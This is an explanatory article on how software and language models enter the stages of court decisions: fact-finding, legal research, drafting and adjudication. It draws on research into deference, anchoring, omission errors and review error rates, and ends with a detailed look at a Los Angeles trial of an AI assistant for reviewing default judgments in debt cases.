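# Automating the stages of judicial decision-making: fact-finding, legal research, drafting and adjudication

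## The stages of a court decision and how quality is measured

Automating judicial decision-making means using software for some or all of the work of reaching a court decision. The software can be a search engine for earlier cases, a risk score (a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or reoffend) or a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that can summarise a case file, answer a legal question or draft a judgment. Most of these tools do only part of the work, because courts reach decisions in stages. Fact-finding is establishing what happened from documents, testimony and other evidence. Legal research is finding the statutes and earlier decisions that govern the case. Drafting is writing the text of the order or judgment, and adjudication is choosing the result.

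Courts also use software to route cases, allocate staff and answer questions from the public. In *JudgeGPT*, a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) distinguish these uses from what they call core judicial functions. All four stages of a decision are core functions.

### One debt claim, without a machine

Suppose a company buys a batch of unpaid credit-card accounts from a bank and sues one of the cardholders in Los Angeles for $3,000. *Racial Disparities in Debt Collection* (2019) describes the usual course of such a suit in the United States. The creditor files a summons and complaint naming the parties and the sum, and the cardholder has a set time to file a formal answer. If she answers, the court sets a trial date. If she does not, the creditor will usually ask for a default judgment, which is a judgment for the claimant because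 the defendant did not respond. Defendants respond in only 6% of the debt collection suits filed in Los Angeles, according to earlier research cited in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026).

Fact-finding in a default case consists of reviewing documents. The file averages about 55 pages, and a research attorney, a lawyer on the court's staff, goes through it before the judge does. The attorney checks whether the complaint includes a contract or a statement showing that the cardholder agreed to the debt, and whether the company can trace ownership of the debt from the bank to itself. The attorney also checks whether a sworn declaration supports the date of the cardholder's last payment and whether the company sued within four years of that date. Worledge and colleagues estimate that this review takes about four minutes a case,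 which they calculated by dividing attorney-hours by requests rather than by timing the work directly.

If the cardholder turns up and says she never had the card, a judge has to hear her and decide whether to believe her. In *Interacting with AI at Work*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) ran focus groups with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. The participants were firm that humans should do this kind of fact-finding. They were less concerned about using AI in appeals, where the facts are mostly settled and setting them out is tedious.

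The routine claim needs hardly any legal research, since the California statute lists what the file must contain. Research is needed when someone questions how to read the list. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which limit the use of second-hand statements as evidence, and a law clerk or research attorney would then have to look up and summarise the authorities. Judges vary in how far they rely on the summary. One of the British judges described a judicial assistant who does research and perhaps analyses the cases, "but I will then go to the cases".

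Drafting a default judgment can mean little more than entering names and a sum. A contested case needs reasons, and courts differ in who writes them. Judges of the UK Supreme Court mostly write their own, which Solovey and colleagues contrast with the practice at the US Supreme Court. In lower courts, the number of cases has more influence on how judgments are written. Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom is a federal judge in Brazil, describe judges who "repeatedly write almost identical judgments", though the phrase comes from a case study by IBM, which sells a product meant to address the problem.

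The judge then grants or refuses the default judgment. If the attorney has found nothing wrong, little is left to decide. So even without software, the judge probably relies heavily on a check that someone else did in a few minutes. Any software should be compared with that arrangement rather than with a judge who reads every page.

### Four stages, each with its own level of automation

The standard way to describe partial automation comes from outside law. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to give system designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. They split decision-making into four stages, each with its own level of automation, meaning how much of the stage the machine does, from none to all. The examples below apply the scheme to the cardholder's case.

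| Stage | What it covers | Low level of automation | High level of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathering, filtering and ordering material | Software makes the scanned file searchable | Software picks the pages the attorney sees |
| Information analysis | Interpreting the material and drawing inferences | Software counts the days from last payment to filing | Software reports that the ownership record is complete |
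| Decision selection | Ranking the options and choosing one | Software lists the options: grant, reduce, refuse | Software chooses "grant" |
| Decision implementation | Carrying out the choice | Software fills in the names and the sum | Software writes and issues the judgment |

A court can therefore be highly automated at one stage and entirely manual at the next, so saying only that it "uses AI" conveys very little. Survey researchers have built on the same four stages to ask people which uses of software in court would produce fair outcomes. Parasuraman and colleagues also insisted that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. An attorney with a tool that reports on the ownership record checks the tool's finding that there are no gaps instead of searching 55 pages for them, and this new task may go wrong in different ways.

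The scheme fits the early stages of court work well and the later stages less well. Researchers who apply it to courts class writing the verdict as implementation, a step that follows the choice of decision. That seems about right for the default judgment against the cardholder, but it is doubtful for a reasoned judgment, because a judge who tries to justify a result may find that the reasons do not hold, and change the result. One British judge told Solovey and colleagues that judges see the written judgment as "an element of judgment that one might find difficult to replicate". A drafting tool can thus affect the choice of decision even though the scheme classes it as implementation, and a draft that arrives before the judge has made up her mind is in practice a recommendation.

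The boundaries between the earlier stages are also blurred. Legal research involves both acquisition and analysis. A search tool that ranks one precedent first and puts another on the fourth page has already sorted them by relevance, which is a kind of legal judgment. Fact-finding also involves both stages whenever it depends on whom to believe. A language model that produces a draft order straight from the case file carries out all four stages in a single step, though the user may see only the last, so the level of automation cannot be set separately for each stage.

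Jamieson and Skraaning, who specialize in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, also have doubts about models of this kind. Replying to a commentary by Kaber, they agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the field should move away from constrained artificial situations. That is a reason to use the scheme for sorting tools but to be cautious about using it to predict what a judge will do with one. Fact-finding, legal research, drafting and adjudication are simpler categories that follow how courts divide the work and leave open whether the draft or the decision comes first.

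### Deference and its errors

At every stage, a person reads the machine's output and may change her answer because of it. Deference means moving one's answer towards that output, whether the output is right or wrong. For example, an attorney defers when she corrects herself after the software flags a gap in the ownership record that she had missed. The correction helps the cardholder, and Worledge and colleagues call this appropriate reliance. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output when one would have been right alone. An override is a decision that departs from the machine's recommendation, and it can also be right or wrong.

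Automation bias is the tendency to accept machine output without enough checking. Over-reliance occurs when someone accepts output that is wrong, so a person can have the bias without over-relying. For example, an attorney who approves every suggestion from the software does not over-rely on it as long as the suggestions are right, and her bias goes unnoticed until one is wrong.

It is tempting to read deference off the rate at which people agree with the machine, but agreement is a poor guide. Take a machine that is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and an attorney who is right on 85%, with errors that fall independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

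0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

That is 78% agreement before the attorney has so much as glanced at the screen.

An improved average can hide over-reliance. In the same example, the machine is right and the attorney wrong on 13.5% of questions (0.90 × 0.15), while the machine is wrong and the attorney right on 8.5% (0.10 × 0.85). If she defers every time, her accuracy rises by five points to the machine's own 90%. But on 8.5% of questions she now gives a wrong answer where she would have been right on her own, and the people harmed by those errors are not the people who gained. If she took the machine's help only where she needed it, she would reach 98.5%. Most of the argument about human oversight is about how much of the gap between 90% and 98.5% real people can close.

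Over-reliance is hard to measure because it depends on whether the reviewer would have been right alone, and nobody can observe the same attorney reviewing the same file for the first time both with and without help. Worledge and colleagues instead give the tool to some reviewers and withhold it from others, then count the cases in which an aided reviewer followed a wrong recommendation and an unaided one got the answer right. This method can measure over-reliance across many cases, but it cannot establish that a particular reviewer over-relied in a particular case. An experimenter can also record a person's answer before and after showing them the tool's output. This captures the individual change, but few courts follow that procedure, and someone who has already committed to an answer may cling to it.

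### What counts as a good outcome

Calling a decision right or wrong in that arithmetic requires a standard, and the standard for court decisions is disputed. The most exact one available is accuracy against a legal checklist. For the Los Angeles debt files, lawyers and court staff reduced the law to seven requirements, three law students independently marked each file, and the majority answer was treated as correct. The students averaged 14.1 minutes a case, more than three times as long as the court's attorneys have.

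Even here the answer key is softer than it looks. On whether the file supported the charge-off balance, the sum outstanding when the bank wrote the debt off, the annotators agreed 92% of the time. But nearly all files pass that test, so people who marked at random with the same high pass rate would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p* for observed agreement and *e* for the agreement expected by chance,

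κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

and the value for the charge-off balance was 0.50, which implies chance agreement of about 84%. Across the five requirements where the measure applies, kappa ran from 0.50 to 0.77, moderate to substantial by the usual convention.

Accuracy is also misleading when defects are rare. Of 204 test reviews, 14 involved a real defect in the charge-off balance, so a reviewer who approved every file unread would have been right 93% of the time. Anyone using accuracy therefore also needs recall (the share of real defects that the reviewer caught) and precision (the share of the reviewer's rejections that were justified). A checklist also covers only the requirements that the law lists, so a file can pass all seven tests even if it concerns the wrong person.

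Courts already record appeal and reversal rates for every kind of case, which makes these measures convenient. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) uses appeals as one proxy for quality in a trial of an AI assistant in Pakistan's courts. An appeal requires a party who knows about the judgment, objects to it and can afford to challenge it. A defendant who never answered the summons is unlikely to appeal, so a court could get many default judgments wrong with little effect on its appeal rate. Reversals are better evidence of error than appeals, but they come from the same self-selected cases, and appeal courts tend to leave the trial judge's findings of fact alone.

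Experts can judge what the counts leave out, such as whether the reasoning makes sense, but rating is slow, which keeps the samples small. For *Vichara* (2026), a system that predicts and explains Indian appeal judgments, legal experts scored 25 explanations from each of four language models for clarity, linking and usefulness on a five-point scale. The researchers did not repeat the exercise over several runs because of the effort involved. These ratings also measure the text more than the result, since a clear and well-connected explanation can accompany the wrong decision.

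Using a language model as the rater removes the limit on sample size but introduces problems that are harder to see. The grading instructions printed in *TrustJudge* (2025), a paper on the inconsistency of such raters, include warnings against favouring an answer for its position, its length or the name attached to it, which suggests that these biases occur. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title after testing the method on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, a tribunal for public-procurement disputes, with experienced members of the chamber as the comparison. One of the human examiners said of the machine-written exam work that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and a rater that responds to fluency will have trouble with such text. Mehmood and colleagues had experts validate their language-model rating before relying on it.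 That helps a good deal, but the model may still reward prose that resembles its own, which matters because one group of judges in the study had a model to write with.

Later offending is a measure of quality only for bail and sentencing decisions. It is appealing because it is a factual outcome, but the data cover only the people whom judges released, since nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done outside. Police records also show arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crimes. A sentence also has purposes besides preventing reoffending, so a judge can depart from the choice that minimises it without making a mistake.

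### How much judges use these tools

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) provides a usable estimate of which stages the software has reached in the United States. It is based on a December 2025 survey of federal judges. In Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), Linna calls it the first study, to the team's knowledge, of judges' AI use based on a random sample of the federal bench. The legal-technology news site LawNext gives the figures. The researchers wrote to 502 judges and 112 replied (22.3%). Of those who replied, 61.6% use at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% (six judges) use one daily, while 17% do so weekly, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely.

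Legal research is the most common use, at 30%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Very few judges use AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents that go on file (1.8%) or to "make decisions" (also 1.8%), and each of those figures represents only about two judges in this sample. Slightly more (4.5%) use it to "inform decisions". These answers suggest that judges use AI mostly for research and very little for drafting or adjudication.

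When asked about particular tasks, 50.9% of judges said they do not use AI in their work, although only 38.4% had reported never using any of the listed tools. Some of the headline 61.6% who had reported using a tool evidently do so too rarely to count it. The margin of error of about nine points covers random sampling error but not bias from who chose to reply. The true share of AI users among the sampled judges would be 14% if none of the 390 who did not reply used AI, and 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but judges with strong views on AI may well have been more likely to reply, and some may have adjusted their answers to what they thought was respectable.

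Judges also do not fully know how their staff use AI. One wrote, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI." The judges reported that 39.8% of their staff teams use it for legal research, about ten percentage points above the judges' own rate. About a fifth of the judges formally prohibit AI in chambers, and nearly a quarter have no official policy. Another judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one on the same question. The AI memo cited 11 cases, 10 of which were hallucinations (invented cases presented as real).

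## Why people defer more to some machine outputs than to others

Reviewers accept some machine outputs more readily than others partly because some take more work to check against their sources. The ten invented cases in the memo were easy to catch because the law clerk had just researched the same question, and anyone can find out whether a case exists by searching for its name. If the memo had cited real cases and got one of them slightly wrong, the clerk would have had to read the opinion to notice. Acceptance also depends on whether reviewers saw the output before forming their own view, and on whether the error is a false statement or an omission.

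### The cost of checking

Suppose software reviewing the cardholder's debt file reports that she last paid on 3 March 2021 and cites page 31. The attorney can check that page in seconds. If the software reports that the ownership record has no gaps, the attorney can confirm this only by reading every transfer document, which is the work the court bought the software to avoid.

The temptation to skip the check is strong because a full reading takes so long for each error it catches. As a rough estimate, if the software is wrong on 8% of files and a full reading always exposes the error, the attorney reads 12.5 files for each error she finds. At 14.1 minutes a file, the pace of the law students who prepared the answer key for the Los Angeles files, that takes almost three hours. If she could check a page reference in half a minute instead, it would take about six minutes. With a better tool,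 a full reading takes even more time per error, rising to 23.5 hours at an error rate of 1%. Human-factors researchers use the term "complacency" for the drop in monitoring that tends to follow, but an attorney with four minutes a file may be spending her time where it does most good, even though she cannot tell in advance which files need a full reading.

People probably also check outputs less when the outputs don't surprise them. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants followed a risk algorithm more when it rated black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. Agudo and colleagues interpret this as participants agreeing with an algorithm that confirmed their own prejudices. If that is right, reviewers are least likely to check the errors that match what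 they already expect.

### An answer seen first

Anchoring is the pull of a first number, answer or draft on a later judgment. It can occur even when checking takes little effort, because a reader who already has an answer in mind weighs the evidence in front of her differently. Agudo and colleagues tested this with a simulated judgment of guilt, using a procedure modelled on RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. An official sees the system's rating and clicks one button to confirm it or another to modify it, so she never has to state her own view.

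In the first experiment, 150 Spanish adults, only 12 of whom had worked or studied in justice, each judged a homicide, a threat and a trespass. Each case had seven witness statements that pointed the same way, two of them less clearly than the rest. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave a final judgment (high, medium or low) with the rating no longer on the screen. The other group gave its judgment before seeing the rating and then confirmed or modified the rating.

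In the case the machine got wrong, 66.2% of the people who had not yet seen its rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. When the people who had judged first then saw the rating, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, and at least 17 of the 49 who had been right gave up the right answer. The group that had seen the rating from the start scored 34.2% at the same step, and a nine-point gap in a sample this small could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Committing to an answer beforehand may have protected a few people, but the group lost most of its initial advantage after seeing the rating.

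However, surprisingly few participants accepted the wrong rating. The table shows the answers they gave with the rating on screen. The scale had only three points, so the "medium" column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Group | Agreed with the witnesses | Agreed with the machine | Chose "medium" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the machine's rating first (76 people) | 26 | 15 | 35 |
| Gave their own view first (74 people) | 32 | 10 | 32 |

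Only 25 of 150 people fully adopted the machine's rating, while 67 chose "medium". Some of those 67 may have been unsure from the start, but the fall in accuracy suggests that the machine's rating caused much of the doubt. Moving from a correct "low" to "medium" is also deference, so counting only the people who agreed with the machine would understate it.

People judged cases more accurately when they saw a correct rating first. In the machine-first group, 63.2% judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen the rating. If each person's answers to the two cases were independent, accuracy per case would be about 79% and 59% respectively. The machine-first group would then be slightly more accurate over all three cases, at about 65% compared with 62%, despite doing poorly on the third.

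In their second experiment, which they registered in advance, Agudo and colleagues asked 260 Spanish speakers from several countries to judge nine cases each, three of them with a wrong machine rating. The evidence was easier this time, with five clear statements per case, and participants rated the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 (low) to 100. When the witness statements indicated innocence but the machine's rating indicated guilt, participants averaged 18.1 if they had not seen the rating and 28.2 if they had. When the statements indicated guilt but the rating indicated innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. Wrong ratings therefore shifted judgments by nine or ten points even when the evidence was easy, though the averages stayed on the correct side of the scale. The benefit of a correct rating was now too small to distinguish from chance.

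With the wrong rating on screen, 29.5% of the machine-first group and 31.3% of the other group got all three of those cases right. Agudo and colleagues conclude that a machine error can lead people to abandon an accurate first judgment. The first experiment supports this better than the second, in which participants gave their own judgment on the 100-point scale but modified the rating on the three-point one, so the before and after answers are not directly comparable. Neither experiment had a group that judged twice without any machine, which would have shown how much people change their judgments when simply asked again.

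Earlier experiments that Agudo and colleagues review give more support to having people judge before they see the machine's output. Green and Chen had people estimate the probability that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and the most accurate were those who answered both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better than those who saw it first, although they did not avoid the error completely. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people to predict reoffending, then showed them a program's prediction and told them that the program was right 68% of the time. Participants changed their answers in only a minority of cases, which may be partly because they had been told the error rate.

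Judging first therefore seems worth doing, but a court could not rely on it as the only safeguard. It also leaves a record of what the person thought before the machine had any influence. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the human decide first and using the machine for a second opinion, with another person or a committee examining any disagreements. That arrangement saves no labour, since someone has to do the whole job before seeing the machine's answer. Drafting tools reverse the order by showing the judge the machine's text before the judge has written anything, and writing assistants can shift their users' opinions.

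### What the machine leaves out

Every wrong rating in those experiments could lead to an error of commission, which means following a machine's incorrect output. An error of omission means missing something because the machine did not flag it. If the software lists three defects in the debt file and leaves out a fourth, an attorney who checks the list carefully will still miss the fourth.

Omissions are harder to catch than false flags because checking for them takes more reading. A false flag sends the attorney to a page, where the document may contradict it. To check whether the software has missed something, she has to read the other 50-odd pages. A long list of flags may make the problem worse, because it gives the impression that someone has reviewed the file thoroughly.

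Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, compared how air traffic controllers performed when software missed conflicts between aircraft and when it raised false alarms. With reliable automation, the controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did by hand. With imperfect automation, their performance dropped significantly, and it was somewhat worse when the software was prone to misses than when it was prone to false alarms. The researchers call this last difference a marginal trend, so it only weakly supports the idea that omissions do more harm. The controllers also felt more confident that they could manage without the software when it was imperfect than when it was reliable, perhaps because people who see a tool fail now and then keep more faith in their own ability.

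A designer can reduce omissions by making the software flag more, but more of the flags will then be false, and reviewers may stop responding to them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) includes two models of how a judge becomes less responsive to risk predictions. In the capacity-constraint model, she has a limited ability to act on "high risk" predictions, so the more of them she sees, the less likely she is to follow the next one, whether or not the earlier ones were correct. In the low-trust model, she becomes less responsive because she learns that predictions were wrong. A court might see the same fall in deference in both cases, but improving the software's accuracy would restore the judge's trust only in the low-trust case.

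### Analysing information or choosing the action

Anchoring, omissions and the effort of checking can arise at any stage of a decision, but human-factors researchers have also asked whether the stage itself makes a difference. In their terms, the degree of automation rises when a machine does more of one stage or takes on a later one. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* illustrates this with alarms. An alarm that identifies a specific critical situation has a higher degree of automation than a simple master alarm, and one that also advises on the response has a higher degree still.

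A meta-analysis from 2014 pools 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The tasks came from fields such as aviation and process control, for example finding faults in a system or routing unmanned aircraft. Students were the participants in 14 of the 18, and only three used experts. Because few of the experiments reported effect sizes, the analysts ranked the conditions within each one by degree of automation and by performance, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then computed Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. With *C* for the number of pairs of conditions that stand in the same order on both rankings and *D* for the number in opposite order, and leaving ties aside,

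τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

which runs from −1 to 1. Averaged across experiments, the results were these:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked, but worse performance once it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall further.

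The analysts then separately examined six experiments that compared automation of information analysis with automation that also selected an action. One, by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, measured how accurately people decided with an automated aid. Across the six, the correlation with performance rose to +0.68 while the automation worked and fell to −0.90 after a breakdown. The analysts concluded that there is a critical boundary between the two stages. Their explanation is that people keep track of the situation when they still have to choose the action, but lose track of it when they only approve a choice.

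The −0.90 is the average of correlations from only two of the six experiments, −0.82 and −1.00, because only those two measured performance after a breakdown. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's experiment was not one of them. A perfect correlation is also easy to obtain with rankings, since an experiment that compares just two conditions and finds a significant difference will produce a τ of exactly 1 or −1, however small the difference. The analysts found the boundary in a comparison they made after seeing the overall results. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis with a plausible mechanism, but two experiments are not enough to establish it.

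Courts also need to know about failures that are less obvious than a breakdown, in which the automation stops and the operator knows she has to take over. If software reports an ownership record as complete when a document is missing, everything on the screen looks normal. The meta-analysis counts errors of omission and commission as measures of situation awareness, along with questionnaires and other tests. The average correlation between automation and awareness was only −0.29. Five of the 11 experiments found less awareness with more automation, four found no relation and two found more awareness.

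### How far the results carry over to judges

There are reasons for caution besides the type of failure. An operator in a simulator has to react quickly and often sees the consequences, while a judge has more time and may never learn that a judgment was wrong. A judge may also have to give reasons, which could expose a bad recommendation or merely require her to find arguments for it. In the meta-analysis, the experiments with experts showed much the same trade-off as the rest, but three experiments are too few to establish that training makes no difference. Agudo and colleagues justify their use of lay participants by citing earlier work reporting that lay people and professionals behave alike in this area, but they did not test this themselves. None of these experiments included professional judges or varied the automated stage within a legal task.

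Research so far suggests that judges are not eager to defer. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the evidence on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole. They find that the scores have at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override the recommendations. They also find substantial gaps in the evidence on how judges respond to AI advice and how that response varies with the judge and the setting. Some of the resistance may be justified, because a judge can consider information the algorithm lacks, such as signs of remorse. But a judge can also be swayed by things that predict very little, such as a defendant's demeanour or her own tiredness.

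Officials who use RisCanvi seem to behave quite differently. They depart from its rating only 3.2% of the time, according to a report that Agudo and colleagues cite, though officials may agree with a rating without deferring to it. Agudo and colleagues contrast this with the fact that only 18% of the inmates whom the system classes as high risk go on to reoffend. The 18% figure covers only high-risk ratings, however, and an official who confirms many low-risk ratings may be right nearly every time.

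Even a trial with real judges can mislead, because the design may change the behaviour it measures. Raji and Liu define a judge's responsiveness as the probability that she follows a recommendation that differs from her own default decision. In their treatment-exposure model, responsiveness depends on how often she has seen the tool before. With *J* for her responsiveness in the next case, *s* for the share of her earlier cases that came with a score and *t* for a threshold, the simplest version is

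*J* = 1 if *s* > *t*, and *J* = 0 otherwise

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, used one judge and showed her the risk score only in even-numbered cases, so she saw it in at most half of her cases. If she would follow the score only when it appeared in at least 60% of cases, she would have ignored it throughout, and the trial would have found no effect. If the court then showed her the score in every case, she would follow it whenever it differed from her own view. Real judges do not change their behaviour this abruptly, and Raji and Liu use simulations based on the trial's data to explore how such behaviour would affect the estimates. Their argument also gives a reason not to assume that the modest effects in the literature would hold in courts that use the tool in every case.

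Analysis and choice may also be harder to separate in law than in a control room. A pilot who knows that an engine is failing still has several decisions to make. In a default case, the law lists seven requirements, and once software reports that all seven are met, the judgment is more or less settled. A court could therefore limit its software to analysis and still get the deference that the experiments associate with choosing the action. Where the law leaves real discretion, as in sentencing, stopping the software before the choice probably leaves more of the decision to the judge.

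### What review does to the error rate

A small model helps to show how much depends on the reviewer. Let *m* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *r* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly rejects. Then

final error = *m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*r*

The first term counts machine errors that survive the review, and the second counts new errors that the reviewer introduces. Take a machine that is wrong 8% of the time and a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors and wrongly rejects 3% of its correct outputs:

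0.08 × 0.4 + 0.92 × 0.03 = 0.032 + 0.0276 ≈ 0.06

Review has cut the error rate from 8% to about 6%, less than one might expect from a reviewer who catches most of the errors. The numbers are illustrative, and the debt trial offers measurements of how many machine errors real reviewers catch. If *c* falls and the rest stays the same, the final error rises as follows:

| Share of machine errors caught (*c*) | Machine errors that survive | Errors the reviewer adds | Final error |
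|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 60% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 4.8% | 2.8% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 6.4% | 2.8% | 9.2% |
| 0% | 8.0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

If the reviewer catches less than about 35% of the machine's errors, the reviewed output is worse than the machine's output alone. The reviewer breaks even when *mc* equals (1 − *m*)*r*, where *m* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *r* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The break-even catch rate therefore rises as the machine improves. With a machine error rate of 4% and the same *r*, the reviewer would have to catch 72% of the errors to avoid making the output worse.

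In practice, *c* and *r* tend to move together. A reviewer who approves nearly everything catches few errors but also rejects few correct outputs. With *c* at 20% and *r* at 0.5%, the final error rate is 6.9%, slightly lower than the machine's alone. So a deferential reviewer may do little damage on average, but she also provides little protection against the machine's errors.

The catch rate, *c*, counts only disagreements that lead to the right answer. In the first guilt experiment, 83% of participants declined to follow the wrong rating, but only 39% gave the right answer while that rating was on the screen. With *m* at 8% and *r* at 3%, the model gives a final error of 4.1% for a catch rate of 83% and 7.7% for a catch rate of 39%. A court that counted how often its staff disagreed with wrong outputs could therefore badly overestimate the value of their review.

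The model describes a single review, but a court decision passes through several. Suppose the software's summary of the debt file dates the last payment a year too late, making an expired claim look timely, and the attorney misses the error. The four-year limit found in the legal research is correct, but the draft applies it to the date in the summary, and the judge finds the reasoning consistent. Everyone after the attorney may have worked carefully, but they checked the draft against a summary that contained the same wrong date.

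Suppose the machine gets a fact wrong in 8% of files, and each of four people independently catches 60% of these errors. About 2 files in 1,000 (0.08 × 0.4⁴) would then end with a wrong fact from the machine. If only the attorney opens the file, 32 in 1,000 would (0.08 × 0.4), because the other three people cannot catch the error. If the person who prepares the draft also checks the payment records and catches 60% of the remaining errors, about 13 in 1,000 would. Even that estimate is optimistic if the drafter has read the summary first, since the date in it may influence how she reads an unclear record. In a contested case, the defendant has a strong reason to point out that her last payment was a year earlier than the summary says, which can make the court check the documents. A cardholder who never answered the summons will not do this, so the error will remain unless someone on the court's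 side opens the file again.

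## Finding facts in case files

Worledge and colleagues built the Default Assistant to save Los Angeles Superior Court staff time when they reopen a case file. The software takes the reviewer straight to the right page. It covers the seven requirements that the court checks before it grants a debt buyer a default judgment. For each one, it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and quotes the supporting passages.

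### From scanned page to cited recommendation

Many pages in the debt files are scanned images, so the first step is optical character recognition, which converts them into text that a computer can search. After trying several products on ten typical files, the researchers chose one that preserves the layout of tables, because a balance is hard to interpret without its column heading. The software then splits the text by page and converts each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

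Each requirement breaks down into smaller questions. For the last payment, the software has to establish whether the complaint gives a date, whether a sworn declaration supports it, and whether the company sued within four years. The software uses retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a language model fetches documents and then answers from them. For each question, it retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that best match the query, and GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, picks out the relevant quotes and tables. A matching program then looks for each quote in the original file, replaces the model's version with the exact wording, and discards any quote it cannot find. The model then writes its recommendation from the remaining quotes. If a file fails one question, it fails the whole requirement.

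A model that answers first and looks for support afterwards can cite a passage that doesn't quite support its answer. In the Default Assistant, the matching step also keeps out invented quotes, but it guarantees only that the quoted words are in the file. The model can still misread a genuine quote, and another page may contradict it. If page 12 gives one date for the last payment and page 40 gives another, an accurate quotation from page 12 can make the date seem settled when it is not.

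Verifying that a document is missing is even harder, because "Not Satisfied" may mean either that the company never filed it or that the software retrieved the wrong pages. The reviewer has to search the file to find out which. Worledge and colleagues report that retrieval seldom failed on the 20 files they used for development.

### What the court had approved

The researchers also audited 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted default judgment. They found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as an expired claim or a gap in the ownership record. In 10%, the company had asked for more than its complaint allowed, so the court should have reduced the sum. In 32%, there were errors that the company should have corrected in an amended filing before judgment.

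The court's staff review as many as 30,000 debt collection requests a year, so a rate of 4% would mean about 1,200 judgments that the court should have refused. But 4% of 188 is only seven or eight files, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 2% to 8%. An earlier draft by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, audited 100 cases and put the three figures at 4%, 4% and 37%. The share that needed a reduction more than doubled between versions, while the share that the court should have refused did not change.

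The researchers picked 92 of the files because the company had requested a default judgment, regardless of how the court ruled. The court granted all 92 requests, including six with a defect that should have prevented judgment. The existing review therefore seems to have stopped almost no requests for failing these requirements.

### The trial with law students

For the trial, 66 law students attended an 80-minute training session that the researchers designed with one of the court's research attorneys. The researchers randomly split the students into two groups in separate rooms. Everyone worked through the same checklist on a website, with ten minutes per file, but only one group saw the Default Assistant's recommendations and quotes. The analysis compares 204 reviews from each group. These 408 reviews are about half of the 792 that 66 people with 12 files each would produce, and the researchers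 do not account for the rest.

The aided students judged requirements more accurately than the unaided group, whose accuracy was about 88%, by 5.3 percentage points. The 6.0% in the paper's abstract is the same gain relative to the unaided group's accuracy. The aided students also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement, or roughly 4.3 minutes per file instead of 5.8. Even with the software, they were a little slower than the court's attorneys, who take an estimated four minutes per file.

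| Requirement | Students alone | Machine alone | Students with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and four-year limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Charge-off balance | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Cardholder's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Ownership record | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

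The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. For each of those requirements, the reviewer has to search many pages for one particular fact, which she can confirm quickly once someone shows her where it is. Checking the ownership record takes more reasoning, and neither the gain in accuracy nor the reduction in time was significant there.

The published rates correspond to 167 wrong answers out of 1,428 (204 reviews of seven requirements) for the unaided students, 106 for the machine and 91 for the aided students. The software therefore cut the students' errors by 76, or almost half, but copying every recommendation without reading anything would have cut them by 61. The remaining difference of 15 errors between the aided students and the machine alone is not statistically significant, so the trial leaves open whether the students improved on the machine's accuracy.

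### The last payment date, worked through

The date of last payment produced the most errors. In 32 of the 204 reviews, the file failed this requirement.

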